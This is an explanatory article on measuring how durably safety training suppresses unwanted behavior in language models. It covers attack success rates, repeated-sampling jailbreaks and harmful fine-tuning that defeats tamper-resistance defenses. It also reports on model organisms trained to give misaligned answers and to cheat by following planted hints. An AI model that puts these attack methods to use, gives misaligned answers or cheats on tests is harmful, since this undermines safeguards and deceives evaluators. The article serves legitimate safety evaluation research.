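# Measuring how deeply unwanted behavior is suppressed in a model

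## What does it mean to suppress a behavior rather than remove it?

A large language model generates text by predicting it one fragment at a time. It first learns to do this from an enormous body of text, in a long stage called pretraining, and shorter later stages shape how it responds to people. Developers often use the later stages to stop something the model would otherwise do, such as explaining how to make a weapon or cheating on a task. This training can eliminate the behavior from every test the developers run while leaving most of what produced it in place. Research on the depth of suppression measures how much it would take to bring the behavior back.

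*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. The researchers started with GPT-OSS-20B, a publicly downloadable model with about 20 billion parameters, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Training on such code also makes the model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it might suggest expired medications to a user who feels bored. The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions a hundred times each, and a second model graded 29.5% of the answers as misaligned. They then tried to remove the behavior with more training. Plain training on 500 safe answers cut the rate to 3.83%. Their own method, PEARL, which has the model practice recovering from the middle of a bad answer, cut it to 1.02%. The original GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.45%,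 so both methods look successful on this test.

Both models were then trained on the flawed code again. After 2,000 examples, the plainly trained model gave misaligned answers 7.21% of the time and the PEARL model 1.15%. After 18,000 examples, the rates were 14.82% and 1.67%, and the gap was similar on 48 other questions. The experiment ranks two ways of suppressing a tendency. It does not show that the tendency was still present in the plainly trained model before this retraining, because the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been trained to misbehave, reached 13.31% after the same 2,000 examples.

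### What a model can do and what it does by default

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training stops. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added beside them. He and colleagues used LoRA both to create their misaligned model and to repair it. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or a particular behavior.

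A model that researchers deliberately give a known fault, like the one He and colleagues broke, is called a model organism. They use it to test repairs, since they know exactly which fault to look for afterwards. However, a fault introduced with a few thousand examples may be stored differently in the weights from one that developed over months of ordinary training, so results on the first may not carry over to the second.

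Much of the confusion about suppression comes from failing to distinguish a capability, which is what a model can do, from a tendency, which is what it does by default. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses may still be able to answer them all. Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology measure a capability, while the share of harmful requests that a model complies with measures a tendency. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing whether safety training survives modification, grades answers to harmful requests for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and separately measures general knowledge and reasoning. Most of the evidence on the depth of suppression concerns hazardous knowledge or refusals. Misaligned tendencies, like the one in the flawed-code experiment, have been studied far less.

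Post-training usually changes what a model tends to do. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) describes it as discouraging a model from using unwanted capabilities on common inputs while leaving those capabilities intact. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner et al., 2024) similarly describes safety training as displacing harmful capabilities without replacing them.

Lee and colleagues also showed that a model's outputs reveal little about whether a capability has been suppressed or removed. They took a small model that had learned English and Korean and trained it until its outputs matched, almost perfectly, those of a model that had learned only English. They then trained a second model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs. Judging by their outputs, neither model knew Korean. But when both were trained on Korean text for 500 steps, the model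 that had originally learned Korean picked it up much faster. The experiment tested a capability, in models of only 100 million parameters, but it isolates the effect of training history well because the two models behaved alike before the Korean training.

Suppression is a change that stops a model from showing a behavior in tests, whether or not the underlying ability or tendency remains. Removal is a stronger condition, and its usual definition comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The "gold standard" it sets is that restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. It treats anything short of this as still worthwhile, particularly for models whose weights stay on a company's servers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, instead distinguishes methods by purpose, separating those that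 aim to erase knowledge from those that only aim to keep it out of the output. It calls the second group more pragmatic because full erasure is hard to guarantee. However, a method's purpose does not determine its result, and the DeepMind standard has the advantage of being testable.

The standard is high for behavior that takes a lot of training to teach, such as expert virology, and very low where 2,000 examples can put a tendency into an untouched model. Suppression can also exceed the standard. In experiments with biomedical text, *DETER* (2026) found that suppression applied during pretraining took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as leaving the material out.

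### Restoration cost

Defining either suppression or removal requires a way to measure what it takes to bring a behavior back. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what a defense against malicious fine-tuning must achieve, drawing on earlier work by Henderson and colleagues (2023) that considered defenses in terms of an attacker's costs. The first of its four conditions is resistance. The defender picks a harmfulness score and a threshold φ, the most harm they will accept, and an attacker trains the model on harmful data for up to a set number of steps. Under strong resistance, the score never passes φ, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, the score can pass φ, but only after more steps than the attacker is able to run. A few months later, *Representation Noising* restated the aim as maximizing the minimum number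 of training steps needed for a successful attack.

That minimum generalizes beyond fine-tuning and beyond attackers. Write M for the suppressed model, A for a stated class of interventions, and a(M) for the model after intervention a. The restoration cost is

C(M) = min { c(a) : a ∈ A, B(a(M)) ≥ b, U(a(M)) ≥ u }

where c is the cost of the intervention, B the score for the unwanted behavior, b the threshold at which the behavior counts as back, U a score for general usefulness, and u the floor below which usefulness may not fall. If nothing in A succeeds, the cost is infinite. Weak resistance then means that C(M), counted in training steps, exceeds the attacker's budget, and strong resistance means that it is infinite.

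The result depends on the choice of every term on the right-hand side, and most of all on the class A. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the rating of a household safe, which might cover 15 minutes against an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools, but not attempts with other tools. Adding methods of attack to A can lower the minimum but never raise it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticizes most tests of open models for considering only fine-tuning, when a person running the model at home can alter prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

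The effort needed to restore a suppressed behavior can be measured in training steps, examples, tokens of text, computing time or the size of a perturbation, and these units do not convert easily into one another. The chosen measure can also leave out preparation. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition for fine-tuning attacks that counts only the training updates, and notes that a figure for total computation must also include any computation done before them.

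The flawed-code experiment shows how much the choice of threshold b matters. The plainly trained model reaches a threshold of 5% misaligned answers within 2,000 examples, but has still not reached 15% after 18,000. The PEARL model stays below both thresholds throughout.

The definition includes a floor on usefulness because heavy training can badly damage a model. A damaged model may agree to every harmful request, and so score badly on a refusal test, yet be too incoherent to help anyone do harm. Hossain and colleagues therefore accept an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The 2024 resistance framework had a related condition, stability, but it applied to the model at release rather than after the intervention.

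### Why tests give an upper bound and no lower one

Nobody can try every intervention in a class as large as "fine-tuning", so a tester tries some and reports the one that restored the behavior in the fewest steps. If that intervention took 280 steps and kept the model useful, the minimum for the whole class is at most 280, but it may be far lower. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give an example with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model from which they had scrubbed one learned task. Restoring the task took 280 steps. After they rescaled some of the scrubbed model's weights in a way that left every output unchanged, restoring it took 25 steps with the same batches of data and the same range of learning rates. This was a single pair of runs, but it is enough to show that 280 was a loose upper bound.

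Failure is even less informative. If ten attempts of up to 500 steps all fail, an eleventh might still work in 50. A lower bound would require an argument that covers every member of the class below a certain number of steps, and no list of failed attempts provides one.

Some defenses that were reported to resist tampering have failed when the attack's settings were changed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method, TAR, as the first to withstand the attacks it considered. For hazardous biology and other weapons knowledge, it claimed robustness to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and *Representation Noising*, another defense with high reported resistance, and found that changing the attack's random seed could make both fail. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters as much. In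 *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a TAR model on hazardous biology at a very low rate, and its accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At five times that rate, accuracy reached 60.9% in about 126 steps, so a test at only the lower rate would have made the defense look durable.

Running the same attack for longer can also overturn a result. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed attack for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, against six defenses on four models. All 72 defended runs ended with the model more harmful than at release. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model at every checkpoint. By the reasoning above, that result is encouraging but covers only one attack, so the effort needed to restore harmful behavior in that model remains unknown.

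### Reasons to measure

Most papers give deliberate tampering as the reason to measure how deeply a behavior is suppressed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, anyone with modest hardware can fine-tune the model, and the developer can no longer intervene. Hossain and colleagues attacked the refusals of 21 open models and found for each at least one attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while meeting the minimum requirement for usefulness. Measuring resistance to tampering requires considering the worst case, so the class of interventions should cover all of an attacker's real options.

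Suppressed behavior can also return by accident when companies or users train a model further for ordinary purposes. To test this, He and colleagues used another model organism, which cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Plain fine-tuning cut its cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%. After training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints, the rate rose to 11.1%. The tendency to give harmful answers, from the flawed-code experiment, did not return under the same treatment. For accidental return, the relevant class is the training people actually do, rather than the attack that takes the least effort.

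A third use of measuring suppression is to gather evidence about inputs nobody has tried. Testers can check only thousands of the billions of prompts that users will send. If a tiny push restores a behavior, some unusual prompt may well have the same effect. The evidence for this is mostly analogical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a technique discovered after release can expose weak safeguards. It cites a case in which better tools and prompting raised performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, but nobody had suppressed that capability.

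Researchers have developed four kinds of measures of how deeply a behavior is suppressed. The most common is the amount of training, in steps, examples, tokens or compute, needed to bring the behavior back. Another is how much information, or how many adjustable parameters, an intervention needs to restore it. The third is the size of the smallest change to the model's internal activations that makes the behavior appear while the weights stay fixed. The fourth is based on the loss landscape, which is how the model's error on the unwanted task changes as its weights change. The curvature of this landscape matters because, as Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain, it limits how large a training step can be and so affects how many steps are needed to bring the behavior back.

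## Why can a single attack success rate mislead?

The most common summary of how well a model's safety training holds up is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which an attack produces the unwanted behavior. Most published figures come from tests that try to make a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses. Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, which change the prompt or the text-generation settings but not the model's weights. A rate of 5% depends on the model, but also on the prompts, the attack, the attack's budget, the number of attempts and the judge that decides what counts as a success.

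### What the rate counts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition as

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some attempt t ≤ K ]

where n is the number of prompts, yᵢₜ is the model's response to prompt qᵢ on attempt t, K is the number of attempts allowed, and J is the judge, a person or program that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack and its budget enter through the responses. Despite its name, the rate is a share of prompts and not of attacks. A prompt that succeeds after 99 refusals counts as much as one that succeeds at once. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects to this and proposes a version that gives a success less credit the more queries it took.

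The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another was a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. An attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages scored 96.0% with the first judge and 2.7% with the second, ranking first of the eight attacks with one and last with the other. The researchers read the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

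The attack's settings matter about as much. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of a jailbreak that puts requests into a code, using 100 prompts. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant succeeded on 17% of the prompts and the average variant on 2.7%, but 43% of the prompts succeeded under at least one variant. A developer who knew only the best variant's score would miss more than half of the vulnerable prompts. For Mistral-7B, the three figures were 81%, 16% and 100%.

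### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack, under stated conditions, achieves a goal drawn from a stated population of harmful requests. Defining that probability requires a criterion for success, a population of requests, the attacker's resources and a rule for combining several attempts into one verdict. The paper argues that a comparison of two rates is sound if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

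The paper finds the same mistake in well-cited jailbreak studies. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, while another method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. For each prompt, their method sampled eight responses under each of 49 text-generation settings and kept the most promising of the 392. GCG got one response per prompt. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two figures therefore do not show which method is stronger.

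Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this experiment to test the effect of the model's settings, mainly temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

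Repeating a plain request is a strong attack on its own. The same researchers sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier survey, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a jailbreak's contribution is only the amount by which it beats the same number of plain requests.

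Even when two rates are meant to estimate the same quantity, errors by the judge can separate them. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. If it recognizes 90% of successes on one model and wrongly flags 30% of failures, it will report 0.60. If the corresponding figures on the other model are 76% and 16%, it will report 0.46. The models would seem to differ in safety when only the judge's errors differ.

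The test prompts can also fail to request anything clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from the earlier survey and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they judged only one a clear violation. A high success rate on such prompts is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

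### Two models that both score 5%

Even with identical prompts, attacks and judges, the success rate can depend on the number of attempts per prompt, and the size of this effect depends on how success is spread across prompts. Suppose two models both score 5% on a single attempt. In model A, every prompt has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. In model B, 5% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. If attempts are independent, a prompt with chance θ succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ. After 100 attempts, model A's rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, while model B's is still 5%.

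| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 5% |
| 45 | 90% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

Models A and B are the two extremes. For a given average θ, the overall rate after N attempts is highest when all prompts have the same chance per attempt and lowest when every chance is either 0 or 1, because 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ rises steeply at first and then flattens. A single-attempt rate of 5% can therefore become anything from 5% to 99.4% after 100 attempts. The models also need different repairs, because safety training has left a small weakness on every prompt in model A, whereas in model B it has worked completely on most prompts and not at all on a few.

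The same ambiguity affects measurements of misaligned tendencies. He and colleagues found that 29.5% of their flawed-code model's answers to eight questions were misaligned. From that average alone, we can't tell whether the model gave misaligned answers to all eight questions about 30% of the time, or nearly always to two or three of them.

Real models fall between A and B. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that for any one jailbreak prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many prompts, this chance often shrinks much more slowly, because some prompts have a very small chance of success on each attempt.

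When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B 50 unmodified requests once each, it refused them all, so the single-attempt success rate was zero. They then asked each one 100 times at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. The success rate rose to 100% according to the judge that looked for refusal phrases, 50% according to the language-model judge, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. They take this to suggest "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", meaning that the training made harmful answers rare on many prompts without ruling them out. They call this a hypothesis, since more samples also produce more incoherent text that a judge may mistake for a harmful answer. Such mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the manual reading also found harmful answers, though it followed no fixed criteria.

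The calculation for model A assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that near-identical prompts, independently varied prompts and attacks that adapt to earlier refusals produce different curves. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a prompt only if the attack's success holds up under repeated evaluation, and warns that the rate can drop sharply as repetitions increase from one to ten. If all ten had to succeed, model A would score practically zero and model B would still score 5%, so B would look more vulnerable than A, the reverse of their ranking when one success is enough.

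### Budget@τ

A tester can report how many attempts an attack needs to reach a chosen success rate, rather than its success rate after a fixed number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines Budget@τ as the predicted number of attempts per prompt needed to reach a target success rate τ. This measures how much effort it takes to restore the behavior, counted in attempts, for an attacker who can only keep trying. Reaching a 90% success rate takes 45 attempts on model A and is impossible on model B.

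Measuring rates at a thousand attempts is expensive, so Feng and colleagues predict them from fewer. They assume that each prompt has its own fixed chance θ of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the true success rate above.) Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over the distribution gives, for large N,

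1 − ASR@N ≈ c × N^(−α)

where ASR@N is the success rate after N attempts and c depends on α and β. The tester estimates α from n attempts per prompt and also observes ASR@n. Writing the same equation for n, dividing one by the other to remove c, and setting ASR@N equal to τ gives

Budget@τ ≈ n × [ (1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ) ]^(1/α)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of prompts within 100 attempts and the target is 95%. The share of prompts on which it still fails must fall by a factor of four, from 20% to 5%. That takes 400 attempts if α is 1, and 1,600 if α is 0.5. When α is small, many prompts have a chance of success close to zero, so the last ones take very many attempts. The formula and the paper's own results both imply that risk grows slowly when α is small, although one sentence in the paper links a small α to rapid growth. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM (α = 0.16) started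 with a higher success rate than one that randomly scrambles the letters of the prompt (α = 0.37). By 15 attempts the scrambling attack had the higher rate, and after 1,000 its rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

The researchers tested the formula on three combinations of attack, model and judge, with 159 harmful requests, a target of 95% and 200 measured attempts per request. They knew the true answers from 10,000 samples of each request.

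| Attack and model | Predicted attempts | Actual attempts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scrambling, Llama-3.1-8B | 466 | 484 | −4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 382 | 320 | +19% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 | −12% |

These predictions are accurate enough for planning a test, but the task was fairly easy. All three true answers are within two and a half times the number of attempts measured, and the third prediction is below that number. In a harder test, which predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts, the average error across 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points. That method assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

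The main weakness is the Beta assumption. It passed a statistical test in only 9 of the 12 combinations, and one of the failures was the combination with the 19% error in the table. A Beta distribution also assumes that no prompt has a chance of exactly zero, which implies that every prompt will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for models more like B, in which a fraction π of prompts never succeeds and the rate levels off at 1 − π. In practice, π is hard to establish because a prompt with a 3% chance of success still fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes that success rates follow a clean power law in the number of attempts, which is another reason to be cautious about predictions far beyond the measured range.

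### Raising the budget

A tester can avoid much of this modeling by increasing the budget and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. The standard statement of this check comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers look for tiny changes to a picture that make a program mislabel it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise plotting an attack's success against the number of optimization steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the number of steps to confirm that success no longer rises. They argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also recommend plotting success against the size of the change allowed to the image. With no limit on the change, every attack should eventually reach 100%, because it could replace the picture with a different one. An attack that falls short of 100% is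 faulty, and its failures are not evidence that the defense works.

If the success rate keeps rising with a larger budget, the original budget was too small. If it levels off, that attack has reached its limit, but another may do better. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a defense that reportedly kept a classifier 48.4% accurate under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 attack steps and to 10% with 250, where it stayed with more steps. Repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%. Running a different kind of attack several times on the images still classified correctly lowered it to zero.

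Zloczower and colleagues applied the check to fine-tuning, where the budget is the amount of training. Of the six defenses they studied, Vaccine, VAA, Booster and SAM-unlearning aim to stop a model from learning harmful behavior, while CTRAP and SDD aim to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. They built each defense into four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then trained each defended model on harmful question-and-answer pairs for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and did the same with the four undefended models for comparison.

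The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely at the start. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and a judge model called StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to the person asking. The average score is not an attack success rate, because it has no threshold for success. They also gave each checkpoint 600 multiple-choice questions to measure general capability. They plotted both scores against the amount of training and call the plots cost curves.

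Across the 72 defended runs, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Stopping the test early could have shown differences between these defenses that were gone by the end of the full run. Most defenses also did little to delay the rise, which in most runs happened during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

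The runs differed more in what happened to capability, as these four at the highest learning rate show.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

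The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, since it produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one released. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker's model did little better than guessing on questions that mostly had four options. It would not count as restored under a definition that requires the model to remain useful. The CTRAP run is borderline because capability fell by about 13%, slightly more than the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues tolerate on a different test.

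VAA on Zephyr is the one real exception, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But even before any attack, the defense had lowered the model's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425.

The study is strong evidence that a test with a short training budget can make a defense look stronger than it is, but weaker evidence about any particular defense. Each run used a single random seed, and changing the seed alone can change such results. All the runs used the same dataset and training objective, and the later steps repeated the same 9,000 examples, so the study varied the length of training but not the amount of new data. The researchers also used the capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defenses. They surveyed 15 defenses and tested six, none of which works mainly by removing harmful information from a model's activations. The curves also don't show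 the fewest steps an attacker would need, because the learning rate climbed gradually over the first 337 steps of a schedule designed for the full run, and someone planning a short attack would raise it sooner.

### Uses of a single rate

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism, noting that testers often look for an "existence proof" of bad behavior rather than trying to measure how common it is. If a developer claims that a model will never explain how to make a certain weapon, one real explanation refutes the claim, whatever the attack or the number of attempts. Someone has to read the answer to confirm that it is real, because a judge that looks only for refusal phrases can count gibberish as a success. A rate of zero does not prove that a weakness is absent. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2-7B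 scored zero on 50 plain requests, but when each was asked 100 times, it gave harmful answers to about 21 of them, by the researchers' informal count.

A single-attempt rate is also the right figure for estimating how often a model misbehaves when people ask only once. If users sent the test prompts equally often, models A and B would both answer 5% of them, and a company counting harmful answers would see no difference between the models unless someone kept asking.

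## How much training brings the behavior back?

Repeated prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, but in a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the suppressed model and records how much training it takes for the unwanted behavior to return. That amount is an upper bound on the minimum training needed to restore the behavior, and it depends heavily on the training data and on how the tester measures training.

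### Running the test

Before training the model, the tester decides how to score the unwanted behavior and sets a threshold above which it counts as having returned. The tester then chooses training data, which might be the material that taught the behavior, similar material, or ordinary data that a customer might use. During training, the tester saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests each one with the same questions. The result is the amount of training before the first checkpoint that scores above the threshold.

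Suppose the behavior counts as back when 5% of answers are misaligned. In the flawed-code experiment by He and colleagues, the plainly fine-tuned version reached that threshold within 2,000 examples, at about 700 if its rate rose in a straight line. A version repaired with reinforcement learning gave 4.30% misaligned answers after 2,000 examples and 5.52% after 6,000, so on the same assumption it reached 5% at about 4,300. The PEARL version was still below 5% after 18,000 examples, so its result is "more than 18,000".

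The figure of 4,300 examples is uncertain. The curve rises slowly, so a small error in the rate causes a large error in the crossing point. Across three random seeds, the rate at 2,000 examples had a standard deviation of 1.90 points, so some runs may already have crossed the threshold by then.

### Steps, examples, tokens and compute

A training step is one update of the weights, calculated from a batch of examples. Training for 100 steps at a batch size of 8 processes 800 examples, and so does training for 25 steps at a batch size of 32. The two runs are the same length when measured in examples, but the first is four times as long when measured in steps.

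Published tests differ by even more. The table compares the flawed-code test with Zloczower and colleagues' test on refusals. An example pass is one reading of one example, so a dataset of 6,000 examples read three times gives 18,000 example passes.

| Run | Steps | Batch size | Example passes | Distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, small batches | 100 | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| Illustration, large batches | 25 | 32 | 800 | 800 |
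| He and colleagues, flawed code | about 141 | 128 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues, refusals | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 | 9,000 |

The refusal test was 1.5 times as long as the flawed-code test in example passes but 24 times as long in steps. Examples also vary in length, from a single line to several pages, so some testers count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Computing time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters the model uses on each one. Which unit matters depends on who might restore the behavior. The number of distinct examples limits someone who has to write them by hand, while compute limits someone who already has plenty of data.

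Training steps and training examples are not interchangeable measures of how much training a model has had. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology for 500 steps, once with a batch size of 4 and once with 8. The second run processed twice as many examples, but the model's scores on hazardous biology and general ability followed nearly the same curves. In this case, the number of steps predicted the result better than the number of examples. However, the comparison covered only one model, which had no special defenses, and two similar batch sizes.

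Training on each dataset for the same number of passes can bias a comparison between them, because larger datasets get more steps. In an earlier benchmark, unlearned models recovered forgotten material best when trained on text about the same topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the benchmark had used one full pass per dataset. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the final score could miss the peak. The researchers repeated the tests with the same number of steps for each dataset, evaluated the model after every step, and reported the highest score. Most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. The score measured overlap with the original model's wording, so some of this recovery may have been of fluency rather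 than knowledge.

### Restoring two misaligned tendencies

The November 2026 study by He and colleagues is one of the few to test misaligned tendencies, and it compares several ways of suppressing them.

To create the hint-following model, the researchers took 2,000 multiple-choice questions and added a cue pointing to a wrong option to 80% of them. The cue might be a professor's supposed opinion or a scrap of grading code. In the training answers, the reasoning refers to the cue partway through, adopts its answer, and then continues as if the problem were still unsolved. The researchers then tested the model on questions it answered correctly without a cue, and measured how often adding one switched its answer to the option the cue pointed to. This happened 70.3% of the time after training and 26.1% of the time with the original GPT-OSS-20B, so the training strengthened an existing tendency.

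They then tried to suppress the cheating with 1,000 new questions that contained cues, each paired with honest reasoning and the correct answer. Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce this reasoning and answer. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. PEARL does the same but also has the model continue from cheating answers cut off at random points, and it scores only the continuation. Prefix-SFT uses the same cut-off answers but trains the model to reproduce a recovery written in advance.

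The researchers retrained each repaired GPT-OSS-20B on the original cheating examples. The table gives the hint-following rate, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Before retraining | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

After 500 examples (only about four training steps), the differences between the methods are small compared with the variation between seeds. After 2,000, every method except PEARL is well above the original model's 26.1%. Stopping the test at 500 examples would have made all four repairs look fairly durable.

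SFT's suppression lasted longer than PEARL's on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. SFT initially cut hint-following to 3.9% and PEARL to 1.6%. After training on 500 cheating examples, both models were at about 7.5%, and after 2,000 the SFT model had the lower rate. He and colleagues suggest that SFT lasted longer because its training data targeted the cue directly. This can't be the whole explanation, since SFT used the same kind of targeted data on GPT-OSS-20B and was less durable than PEARL there.

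No specific cue triggers the harmful answers caused by training on flawed code, so for that model the researchers used 500 general safety prompts with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. They also tested several methods from other work, including fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of secure code. GRPO and PEARL each began with a short round of SFT. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after retraining on flawed code.

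| Method | Before | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 11.41% | 14.82% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 5.12% | 8.86% | 10.38% | 12.54% |
| Secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 14.87% | 15.03% | 16.84% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 5.96% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.65% | 1.67% |

The misalignment rate just after suppression is a poor guide to how long the suppression lasts. Prefix-SFT's rate started at half of GRPO's and ended at twice GRPO's. Prefix-SFT and PEARL both use the beginnings of bad answers, so seeing those beginnings was evidently not enough to make the repair durable. Unlike Prefix-SFT, PEARL has the model work out how to recover from them and rewards it when it succeeds.

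Some of PEARL's advantage comes from generating more answers per prompt, up to three times as many as GRPO. He and colleagues therefore also compared the two with 24 answers each, without the initial round of SFT. After 18,000 examples of flawed code, GRPO's misalignment rate was 3.22% with eight answers per prompt and 1.50% with 24, while PEARL's was 0.12%. Skipping SFT also helped GRPO, whose rate had reached 6.28% with it.

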